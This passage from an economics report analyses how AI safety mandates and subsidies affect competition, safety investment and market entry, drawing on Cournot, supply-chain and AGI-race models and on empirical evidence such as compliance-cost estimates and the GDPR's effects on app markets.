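The guidelines also set an "adding-up condition", under which the effects of several small rules should sum to the effect of one large rule with the same requirements. In the example, assessing the two measures in sequence satisfies this condition in either order. Assessing the mandate first gives 2 − 7 = −5, and assessing the subsidy first gives −6.57 + 1.57 = −5. But assessing each against a market with neither gives 2 − 6.57 = −4.57 instead of the true total of −5. This error can easily occur when two agencies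 each assess their own measure and somebody later adds up the results.

Averaging each measure's effect over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains this method, which comes from a formula for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. With two measures, there are only two orders to average. The mandate's share is (2 + 1.57)/2, or a price rise of 1.79, and the subsidy's share is (7 + 6.57)/2, or a fall of 6.79. The shares add up to the true total of −5, and a measure that doesn't change the result in any combination gets a share of zero.

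The method requires the assessor to solve the model for every combination of measures, which takes four runs for two measures but 1,024 for ten, so Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping measures. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) develops a version of the method for such groups. Audoly and colleagues also warn that the shares are hard to interpret as proportions when some are negative. Here the subsidy would account for 136% of the price fall and the mandate for −36%, so an assessor should report the shares as price changes.

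The average is useful for a retrospective report on what each program contributed. A legislature that already has a mandate and is considering a subsidy needs the figure of 7 instead, because a market without the mandate is not one of its options. If both measures are still under discussion, the table of all four combinations is more informative than any single figure for either measure.

### Firms that choose their own fixed costs

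So far F has been a cost that firms cannot control. But a developer chooses how much to spend on training, and it spends more when its rivals do. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton called this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning that firms choose the amount and cannot recover it if they leave the market. He combined theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the spending was often on advertising.

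A larger market has room for more firms when fixed costs are outside the firms' control, but when firms compete through their fixed spending, growth can raise that spending instead. In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend a total of S and each of n equal firms earns S/n² before fixed costs. If S is 2,025 and the fixed cost is 81, exactly five firms break even. If S doubles and the fixed cost stays at 81, seven firms can survive. But if competition over quality also doubles each firm's fixed spending to 162, only five can survive.

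How far the spending escalates depends on how expensive quality is. Suppose that raising quality by 1% requires β% more spending. The number of firms that break even then satisfies

n + 1/n = 2 + β/2.

With β = 6.4 the answer is five firms. S does not appear in this equation, and neither does the general level of costs.

If safety testing adds 10% to the cost of reaching any given level of quality, the same five firms are predicted to survive, spend the same total and charge the same price, but offer about 1.5% lower quality. An assessor who examined only prices and the number of firms would find no effect. A subsidy that pays 10% of every developer's training bill is predicted to raise quality by about 1.7% and attract no new firm, because the existing firms spend the money on larger training runs.

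A developer cannot reduce a flat audit fee by building a weaker model, but the fee can still drive a firm out of a small market. The survivors then have more to gain from being the best, and in this model each of four firms spends about 10% more on quality than each of five did. That spending offsets part of the extra profit that the Cournot model predicts for survivors. The flat fee matters less as the market grows. In a market ten times as large, each firm spends 810 on quality, and an audit costing 39 adds less than 5% to that. So for frontier developers with very large training budgets, the plain Cournot model probably exaggerates how many firms a flat-fee audit drives out.

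The calculation also makes the number of firms look more predictable than it is. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews the "bounds approach", which looks for the lowest concentration a market can sustain instead of one exact structure. An assessor who follows this approach should treat a calculated result of five firms as the most the market can support. There may be fewer for reasons unrelated to the measure.

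### Incumbents that benefit from a rule

In the mandate example, four of the five firms end up better off, so any firm confident of surviving has a reason to support the mandate. That reason is much stronger if the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the firm. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983) showed how a dominant firm can profit by making its competitors less efficient. The firm doesn't have to lose money first or force a rival to close, as it would if it cut prices to ruin the rival. The paper also notes that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

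Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take its price as given. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it raises its own average cost. How far that price rises depends on the increase in the small rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit:

price rise = (increase in rivals' marginal cost) / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)εₛ)).

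Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is how strongly customers respond to price, and εₛ is how strongly the rivals' supply responds to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. A rule that adds $2 to the rivals' marginal cost then lets the dominant firm charge $1 more. If compliance adds 20 cents to the dominant firm's own average cost, the firm gains 80 cents on each unit.

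The Cournot example can include the same asymmetry. Three of the five firms already screen their models' answers in the way a new rule requires, and for the other two, screening costs 3 per unit. At the old level of output, complying would cost those two firms only 60 in total. One of them leaves, and the price rises to c + 12.6. The other earns about 11, while each of the three that already complied earns about 78 instead of 19. Customers lose 127. An assessor who spread the same cost evenly over all five firms, at 1.2 per unit, would find that no firm leaves and the price rises only to c + 11.

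A model with identical firms therefore understates both the price rise and the survivors' gains when a rule falls harder on weaker rivals. Leading companies can profit from such a rule, so their support is poor evidence that it is harmless to competition. Their support isn't evidence of a plot either, since a company may sincerely want a rule that is also profitable for it. What each firm would have to change to comply is more useful evidence of the rule's effect on competition.

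Audits don't fit the original theory perfectly because the literature traditionally dealt with variable costs, as *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) points out. In the Cournot model, raising a rival's fixed cost doesn't change its output unless it leaves, so doing this is profitable only if the rival closes or stays out of the market. California and New York also put their heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, which burdens the largest firms and spares their smaller rivals. A model with identical firms could overstate the harm that such a rule does to competition.

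### Markets that had too many firms

Losing a competitor can leave society better off. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that when products are identical and firms have fixed costs, free entry tends to attract too many firms. This happens because a new firm takes much of its business from existing ones. Those sales add to the new firm's profit, but society gains only from the additional output.

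In the example, the fifth firm sells 10 units. The other four would have made eight of those sales, so total output rises only from 48 to 50. Before the firm's fixed cost is subtracted, the two extra units add 22 to total surplus, which is consumer surplus plus profits. The fixed cost is 81, so the firm's entry reduces total surplus by 59 even though the firm earns a profit of 19.

With a demand curve like the one here, free entry gives (n + 1)² = (a − c)²/F, while total surplus is highest when (n + 1)³ = (a − c)²/F. Mankiw and Whinston calculate that if three firms would be best, seven enter, and if eight would be best, twenty-six enter. The excess entry wastes only 7.8% of the potential surplus in the first case and 3.8% in the second. With a − c = 60 and F = 81, and counting only whole firms, three would be best and five enter.

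Accounting for exit reduces the estimated loss from the mandate. With five firms held constant, total surplus falls by the full compliance bill of 195. With exit, the four survivors pay 156 for audits, but society also saves the net 59 that the fifth firm was wasting, so the loss is 97. The five-firm compliance bill is about twice the true cost to society, although it excludes the 98 that customers lose.

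The subsidy performs worse. With the number of firms held at five, it raises total surplus by 37.5, because the firms were producing too little and the subsidy encourages them to produce more. Once a sixth firm enters, total surplus is 36.9 lower than without the subsidy. Customers gain 350, but taxpayers pay 339 and profits fall by 48. The sixth firm spends 81 on fixed costs and adds 6.6 of value. Before counting any safety benefit, the subsidy would therefore look worthwhile in a fixed-structure comparison but not in a free-entry one.

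These results count a dollar of profit the same as a dollar saved by customers, so an authority that cares only about customers should still treat the fifth firm's exit as a loss of 98. The results also assume that the firms sell identical products. Mankiw and Whinston found that variety can reverse the result, because a firm with a distinctive product creates value for customers that it cannot fully collect as profit. If the developer that leaves had the only model good at a particular language or kind of work, the Cournot figures understate the harm. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, showed that there are always too few firms if each new one leads the others to produce more instead of less.

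Shared ownership can also lead to too few firms. *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) concludes that when competing firms share owners, they compete less hard, fewer of them enter, and an increase in entry costs deters more entry than it otherwise would. A mandate with a high fixed cost would then do more damage than the basic model predicts.

The result can also reverse when firms compete very hard on price. Mankiw and Whinston describe a market in which one firm would charge the monopoly price, but two would undercut each other until the price equaled the cost of a unit. The second firm would never recover its fixed cost, so it stays out, even though society would be better off with it. AI investors may be paying to keep such a firm in the market, if the observers Korinek and Vipra cite were right that prices barely covered variable costs.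 With the numbers used here, suppose investors support two firms that both sell at unit cost, and a mandate leads them to stop funding one. The price rises from c to c + 30, customers lose 1,350, and total surplus falls by 369 before counting the remaining firm's audit cost.

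## What models of AI safety regulation predict, and what each holds fixed

The Cournot example included what firms paid for audits but not how safe their products were. Economists and computer scientists have also built models in which companies choose how much to spend on safety, so a mandate or subsidy can change that choice. These models make conflicting predictions. A minimum standard can lower safety in one model but not in another, and a subsidy can make a catastrophe more or less likely. Most of the models also fix the number of firms, so they give fixed-structure comparisons even for rules that could drive firms out of the market.

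### A weak standard that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a supply chain with two companies. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist raises safety from zero to a level of its choice, and the specialist can raise it further. Either company can stay out, in which case both earn nothing.

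In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each raises safety by 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The generalist can now skip safety work, since the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist's profit falls to 0.0049 but is still positive, so it stays in business, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, the generalist could not have done this profitably, because a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 0.25, which would have halved the revenue.

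With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this way, by up to 25%. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one of 0.50 or more cannot lower safety. In the published version of the example, the companies take the standard into account when they split the revenue. The generalist then gets about 88% of it, each company raises safety by 0.245, and the specialist makes no profit.

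Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both companies in this kind of market get a share of the revenue, some weak standard on the specialist alone will lower safety, though not necessarily every one. The regulator can avoid this by setting suitable standards for both companies. Requiring the generalist to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1 doubles safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without these standards, each company does too little because it pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half of the revenue from them.

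Companies may therefore support a safety mandate because it binds their business partners. They may also support it because it can raise their rivals' costs, as the previous section explained. An assessor can try to distinguish these motives by checking whether supporters want the rule to cover their suppliers and customers or mainly their competitors.

The model does not include competitors, however. A numerical example has three specialists, but each works in a different field. If a specialist leaves, nobody replaces it and no rival gains its customers. Yet the backfiring standard leaves the specialist with almost no profit, so even a small audit fee would make it leave unless the generalist did more of the work. New specialists would also have little reason to enter.

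### Why the standard does not backfire in Tsoy's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a similar supply chain. One provider sells access to its AI model to two or more competing firms, for example travel agencies that run chatbots. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and decide how much to produce, as in the Cournot model. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, cost the firms money. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

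Each firm wants to minimize the sum of what accidents and safety training cost it. If k is the amount of safety training behind its product, measured in useful data points, that sum is

bA/k^β + λk

and it is lowest at

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the firm's cost per additional data point, b is how much poor safety training adds to unit cost, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. A is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises.

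If the provider has supplied less than k_m, each firm makes up the difference; otherwise, the firms add nothing. Suppose k_m is 100 and the provider supplies 60, so each firm adds 40. A standard of 95 changes nothing because the total is already 100. If the provider cut its contribution to zero, the firms would replace all of it with or without the standard, so the standard doesn't give the provider a new way to shift work onto its customers.

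In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each further step costs the specialist more than the last but brings in the same revenue, so without a standard it adds 0.25 wherever it starts. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, every data point costs the same but adds less benefit as the total grows, so a firm aims for a particular total.

This explains standards up to k_m. But suppose the provider supplies 150 by itself and the regulator requires 140. The provider could stop its safety training and leave the firms to reach 140, but in Tsoy's model it would lose money. The provider and the firms negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, and it depends on what each firm gains from the AI model minus what the firm spends on its own safety training. Firms that must spend more on safety therefore pay the provider less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the two companies agree on how to split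 revenue before either invests, so the specialist's costs do not reduce the generalist's share.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modeling downstream competition and bargaining directly. Competition seems the least important of these differences, since in Tsoy's approximation each firm's safety investment doesn't depend on what its rivals invest. The costs and the contract would prevent backfiring even if the firms barely competed.

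Strict standards raise safety in Tsoy's model but reduce profits. Firms may stop using the AI model, and a strict standard for the provider may drive the provider out of the market. The number of competing firms stays the same, however, because a travel agency that gives up its chatbot goes back to its old way of working and stays in business. An assessor can use Tsoy's model to study whether a mandate would slow AI adoption, but not whether it would leave customers with fewer travel agencies.

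Subsidies raise safety only if they go to the right company. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 80 of the 100 data points instead of 60, each firm cuts its own contribution from 40 to 20 and the products are no safer. A subsidy to the firms would make the products safer because it raises k_m itself. The provider is the right company to subsidize when it already supplies so much that the firms add nothing.

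### What happens to a subsidy when new firms enter

Tsoy's formula can also show how much entry might change a subsidy's effect. Tsoy keeps the number of firms fixed, so the calculations below that allow entry and exit extend the formula and are not the paper's own results.

The number of firms affects safety investment through A, which is proportional to

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 + γ(m − 1))²

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. Suppose γ is 0.5, β is 1 and the firms do at least some of the safety training themselves. With β = 1, the formula for k_m becomes √(bA/λ). A subsidy that halves λ then multiplies safety investment by √2, a rise of 41%.

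If the subsidy also attracts two new firms, m rises from two to four. The expression above then falls from 0.32 to 0.245, so A falls by 23%. Each firm sells less and gains less from making each unit safer. Investment behind each product rises to only √(2 × 0.765) = 1.24 times its original level.

The difference is larger for total accidents, because four firms sell more than two firms do. The table sets every figure to 100 before the subsidy. "Avoidable accidents" are those that more safety training could prevent.

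| | Safety investment behind each product | Avoidable accidents per unit sold | Units sold | Total avoidable accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, no subsidy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two firms, subsidy | 141 | 71 | 100 | 71 |
| Four firms, subsidy | 124 | 81 | 143 | 115 |

With market structure held fixed, the subsidy prevents 29% of avoidable accidents. If two firms enter, there are 15% more accidents than before the subsidy, although every product is safer. Customers also get 43% more of a product they want, so the increase in accidents doesn't make the subsidy a failure.

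The calculation works in reverse for a mandate. If a flat audit fee drives out one of four firms, each survivor invests 6.5% more in safety and total avoidable accidents fall by 18%, mostly because customers buy 12.5% less. An assessor should therefore report accidents per unit as well as the total, or a mandate could appear to improve safety when it mainly reduces sales.

When the provider does all the safety training, entry raises safety investment instead of lowering it. The provider's work benefits every firm, so more customers make that work more profitable. Suppose firms pay the provider a subscription, and the exponent that converts the provider's data into useful data for the firms is 0.5. With two firms, a subsidy that halves the provider's training costs then raises safety investment by 26%, or by 45% if the number of firms also doubles. An assessor therefore has to find out who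 does the safety work before predicting whether entry will weaken a subsidy.

This analysis assumes the move from two firms to four. Estimating that change would require the firms' fixed costs and profits, as in the Cournot calculation. The four firms would also do 41% more safety training than would maximize their joint profit, compared with 15% more when there are two, because each firm gains partly by taking sales from the others. More competition can therefore reduce safety investment and still leave it above the level the firms would choose together.

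### A subsidy that costs more than customers gain

Tsoy asks whether a subsidy raises safety investment, while Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, ask whether a computing subsidy is worth its cost to the public. Their model has one provider and two competing firms, such as two makers of AI legal assistants. The provider sets one price for adapting its AI model to a firm's data and another for using the adapted model. The firms then choose how much data to use, which determines quality, and finally set their own prices.

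The government pays a share of the provider's computing costs for adapting models. Beijing, for example, offers subsidies of up to 30% of computing expenses, and Shenzhen up to 50%. In the model, the provider passes on some of the saving, the firms use more data, and customers get better products. Customers always gain, but their gain exceeds the cost of the subsidy only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When they are expensive, the firms improve their products too little to justify the subsidy. A subsidy rate that is too high also leads firms to use so much data that the cost to the government exceeds the benefit to customers.

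This test compares the subsidy with customers' gains but not with profits, so a subsidy could fail it and still create more value than it costs.

Policies that strengthen price competition, such as rules on clear pricing, show the opposite pattern. They help customers when computing or data preparation is expensive and can harm them when both are cheap. Lower prices reduce what a firm earns from better quality, so it uses less data and quality falls. If costs are high, the fall in quality is small and customers gain overall.

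Qian and colleagues treat the intensity of competition as given, so a subsidy does not change it. If a real subsidy attracted new firms, it would probably strengthen price competition. In the model, stronger price competition could hurt customers when costs are low, which is also when subsidies are most likely to be worthwhile. Entry could therefore offset part of a subsidy's benefit. This inference is loose because the model has only two firms, and a new firm would bring another product as well as lower prices.

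Safety is not a separate variable in the model, but the results apply to safety that customers can see and will pay for. A duty to publish test results might help customers compare products on safety, which would strengthen competition on quality. In the model, stronger competition of this kind always benefits customers, and it raises the provider's profits but lowers the two firms' profits. With free entry, the lower profits might drive one of the two firms out, which would weaken competition again.

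The choice between the two policies also depends on the baseline's forecast of computing costs. As computing gets cheaper, a subsidy that was once too expensive can become worthwhile, and a policy to promote price competition can stop helping customers.

### Races to build the most capable system

The supply-chain models describe companies that sell to customers every year. Race models describe developers competing for a large prize that goes to whoever first builds a very powerful system. In these models, safety work takes resources away from the race, and a disaster hurts everyone, including careful developers.

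*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, February 2023) presents an early model of how computing prices affect a race between AI developers. In the model, all developers decide at the same time how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The government can change the price of computing for all developers or for just one.

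Whether cheaper computing improves safety depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by 1.5%. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster fall by 16%. If each 1% gain in performance lowers safety by only 0.5%, those odds rise by 19%. With identical developers, a general computing subsidy therefore increases the risk in the first case and reduces it in the second.

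Jensen and colleagues also asked whether a government should subsidize the leader or a laggard. When more capable systems are much harder to make safe, helping the laggard tends to be worse, because two evenly matched developers neglect safety to stay ahead of each other. Helping the leader lets it spend more on safety. But if the difficulty rises steeply enough with capability, the best option is to subsidize neither. Subsidizing the developer that worries most about safety isn't a reliable alternative, since its rival may respond by spending less on safety.

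A very large subsidy to one developer can make the chance of a disaster as small as the government likes, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and the developer no longer needs to put performance first. The safety gain therefore comes from destroying competition, and an assessor has to report both effects. The gain also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a more capable system earned its developer more, even a developer without rivals would have a reason to neglect safety.

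The model does not let developers enter or leave, so according to the paper it probably does not describe situations well where some would rather not take part. The results are patterns found by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not general proofs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of developers. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety, hoping to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If more developers share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and it is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

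There is also a critical number of developers below which each expects to gain from building AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by treating the decision to invest as a problem of timing under uncertainty. Its "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which companies invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it.

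Giving each developer more resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of developers is below the critical number, because developers put some of those resources into safety. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the risk. AGI arrives sooner in both cases.

Entry therefore matters especially for a computing subsidy. Suppose the critical number is five (an invented figure) and there are four developers. In a fixed-structure comparison, subsidizing all four could reduce the risk. If the subsidy also attracts two more, the market passes the critical number, and both the new developers and the extra resources increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare markets of different sizes in their main results, so an assessor can use those results to judge the consequences of entry, but needs other evidence on whether a subsidy would cause entry.

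The same results suggest that a mandate could have a benefit the Cournot model leaves out. If compliance costs drive out one of six developers, customers may pay more, but the race may become safer. UChicago Harris reports that the economists favor combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A competition authority would find it hard to count the loss of a competitor as a benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a developer can benefit from a credible commitment to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. A mandate that binds every developer could have that effect without driving anyone out.

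Later race models hold other things fixed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a constant rate that neither can change. When tied, both pause if their systems are only a little ahead of safety research and race if they are far ahead. A subsidy for safety research could be represented as a faster rate, but even a rate close to the developers' top speed doesn't rule out a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) keeps each developer's share of research constant and separates three reasons for racing: impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A less crowded market is therefore not necessarily safe, because a developer with no rivals could still be impatient.

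### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Some of these conflicts arise because the papers cover different subjects. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competing developers make a catastrophe more likely, while Tsoy suggests that the number of providers would not qualitatively change the results on safety investment. Both could be right, because Tsoy studies ordinary errors that customers notice, while the race model covers disasters that end the market. No experiment could show which meaning of "safety" is correct, so an assessor has to choose a model that matches the harm the mandate is meant to prevent.

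Tsoy finds that subsidies raise safety investment, and Qian and colleagues find that subsidies can cost more than they are worth. These results are compatible because Tsoy does not weigh the benefits against the public cost.

The disagreement about backfiring is easier to test. Providers sometimes weaken or remove a safety filter when they release a new version of a model. If the businesses that use it then add enough safeguards to restore the previous accident rate, they are behaving like the firms in Tsoy's model. If they add only their usual safeguards, a weak standard that applies only to those businesses is more dangerous. Contracts also provide evidence, because backfiring is more plausible where companies agree in advance to share revenue than where they renegotiate fees after seeing the model and the cost of making it safe.

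Researchers should also be able to measure how much harder safety becomes as AI systems improve. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this determines the effect of cheaper computing. Developers could record how much computing power each new AI system needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of safety tests. Such tests cover only known dangers, so the result would be a lower limit on the difficulty.

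The critical number of developers is much harder to find because it depends on how much developers think AGI is worth and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and they have reasons to misstate both. Researchers could still test one step of the argument by checking whether developers moved computing power from safety to speed when a strong new rival such as xAI appeared. They would need the developers' internal records and more than a simple before-and-after comparison.

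## Estimating the missing baseline from data

The examples in the last two sections used invented costs and demand. For a real mandate or subsidy, an assessor has to use what firms actually spent, charged and did to estimate what the market would have been like without the measure. The four main methods, from least to most work, are adding up compliance costs, comparing covered firms with uncovered ones, building a weighted comparison group, and modeling the whole industry. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work. Each method rests on an assumption about how competition responds to the measure, and adding up compliance costs assumes no response.

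### Adding up compliance costs

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of firms a rule covers by the hours each will spend complying and by an hourly wage, then adds the cost of purchases such as audits. This is a strict fixed-structure comparison because it also holds prices constant.

Even the hours that compliance takes are hard to estimate. Rinehart (2025) examined official estimates for two sets of American rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. California's privacy rules require many businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data and to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. After talking to people in the industry, economists working for the state estimated that risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40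 an hour.

The total cost depends on how many businesses need a risk assessment. If all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law need one, the first-year cost is $354 million, and if only a quarter do, it is $89 million. The economists averaged three scenarios and reported $207 million. Rinehart rightly objects to the averaging, because readers learn more from the range.

The second estimate is closer to frontier AI. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and the number of companies at between zero and 15. Dividing by 15 gives 333 hours each, but with five companies the same total would be 1,000 hours each. Industry groups called the estimate far too low, and one chief executive put the cost at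 $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $34,000, so the two figures differ by a factor of at least 17. (The executive runs a cryptocurrency payments company, which probably wouldn't have had to report.)

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play the compliance officer of a covered company and estimate the hours.

| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
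|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate the burden, but the first-year figures only partly support this. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official 120 hours, and its figure for federal reporting is lower than the official one. The case is stronger for later years of the California rules, where all three chatbots gave more hours than the state did. But nobody checked any of these numbers against time sheets. The agreement between Claude and Grok is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots on much of the same text. Newer models might answer differently than these did in March 2025, but their answers would need the same check.

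Some of the long-run totals also look wrong. Rinehart puts the ten-year total of the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. The official figures are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion.

Official estimates of paperwork burdens have a poor record too. According to Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

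To judge effects on competition, though, an estimate only has to be accurate enough to show whether a firm might leave the market. At the highest figure in the table, 1,140 hours, and the highest rate Rinehart mentions, $395 an hour for contract engineers, the work would cost about $450,000. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold. The estimates differ by a factor of four, but even the highest cost would not drive out a company of that size. The same cost could matter a great deal to a laboratory with ten employees.

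### Comparing covered firms with uncovered ones

Accounting shows what firms pay, but not what happens to prices or entry. For that, economists usually look for firms the rule doesn't cover and compare the two groups over time. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before).

Subtracting the change in the group not covered by the rule removes the effect of factors common to both groups, such as cheaper chips. The method assumes that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

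Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its rules with types for which it did not. Companies produced more and better new technologies in the deregulated types relative to the others, and the increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, studied the FDA's rules for medicines and used productivity trends in Britain as the comparison. Small American drug companies suffered severe losses in research productivity, while the largest apparently benefited from the rules because their sales grew.

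The method has a second assumption, which is that the measure doesn't affect the uncovered firms. When it does, economists call this interference, and among close competitors it is hard to avoid. Suppose a safety rule covers the large developers in a market and exempts the small ones. Everyone charges 10 before the rule. Afterward the covered firms charge 12. The exempt firms have no new costs, but their rivals have become more expensive and competition has softened, so they raise their price to 11. Nothing else has changed, so the true effect on covered firms is 2. The comparison reports

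(12 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 1.

The method measures the effect on covered firms minus the effect on exempt firms, so it is least accurate where the two groups compete most closely. If the exempt firms sold near-perfect substitutes, they could match their rivals' price of 12, and the comparison would show no effect from the rule.

The error grows when the assessor uses the estimate to calculate a total. If each group of firms sells 50 units and sales barely change, customers pay 150 more, with 100 going to the covered firms and 50 to the others. An assessor who multiplies the estimated price increase of 1 by the 50 covered units reports 50, a third of the actual increase in what customers pay.

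Interference can also make an effect look too large. If device makers moved engineers from the device types the FDA still regulated strictly to the types it had deregulated, innovation would rise in one group and fall in the other, and the difference Rogers measured would include both changes. British and American drug companies sell in many of the same countries, so the British companies in Thomas's comparison group could have gained from the American companies' troubles.

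An assessor can reduce the problem by comparing separate markets instead of rivals in one market. Average market prices also reflect the effects of a firm closing, whereas a comparison of individual firms can only follow the ones that survive. But markets far enough apart to avoid interference may also have different trends, while close rivals have more similar trends but affect each other.

### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

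The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It is a useful precedent for AI rules because it imposed new duties on digital companies around the world, and economists have had great trouble finding companies it did not affect.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply more than 27,000 top websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors, and concentration among vendors was 17% higher, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares of all firms). Websites that dropped vendors tended to keep the big ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped just one, it almost always kept Google's.

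This is a before-and-after comparison. Johnson and colleagues rejected websites outside Europe as a comparison group because the law applies to those that target Europeans, and because some sites changed their practices for everyone. They therefore trust the first week's results most. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, though the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had scrutinized most. The law may still have been reducing the overall number of vendors, because websites had been adding them before it took effect and could have had more by then without it. The study shows that market shares shifted toward Google and Facebook, but it has no data on what vendors charged, so it doesn't show that websites paid more.

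Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported much larger effects. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. They looked for an unaffected region and didn't find one. In the year after the law began, 42.1% of apps from European developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside Europe. A difference-in-differences estimate from those figures would be close to zero, which could mean that the law affected developers everywhere or that something else did.

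Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, offer another explanation in *Response*, which is that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, and about half a million had gone by the end of April, before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, kept about the same number of apps through the second quarter of 2018.

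Comparing Google's app store with Apple's can show whether a cause was specific to Google, but not what would have happened without the GDPR, which covered apps in both stores. The mass disappearance of apps happened only at Google, so Google's clear-out probably explains much of it. But Janßen and colleagues found that the entry of new apps fell by half in both stores, and the clear-out can't explain the fall at Apple. The fall in entry is therefore stronger evidence of the GDPR's effect, although a general loss of interest in making apps could also explain it.

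The entry result also matters more to customers. The apps that disappeared made up only about 3.3% of usage, but the apps that developers never launched might have been more valuable, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues tested this by measuring usage of the apps that did launch. Entry fell by 47.2% and the new apps' share of usage fell by 45.3%, so the missing apps would have been roughly as popular as those that launched.

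To estimate the harm, they needed to know how easily users could switch to another app. Their model measures this with a parameter σ, which is 0 if apps are no closer to one another than to using no app at all and 1 if they are perfect substitutes. They estimated it at 0.36. Losing 47.2% of apps at random then leaves users with about

(1 − 0.472)^(1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.66

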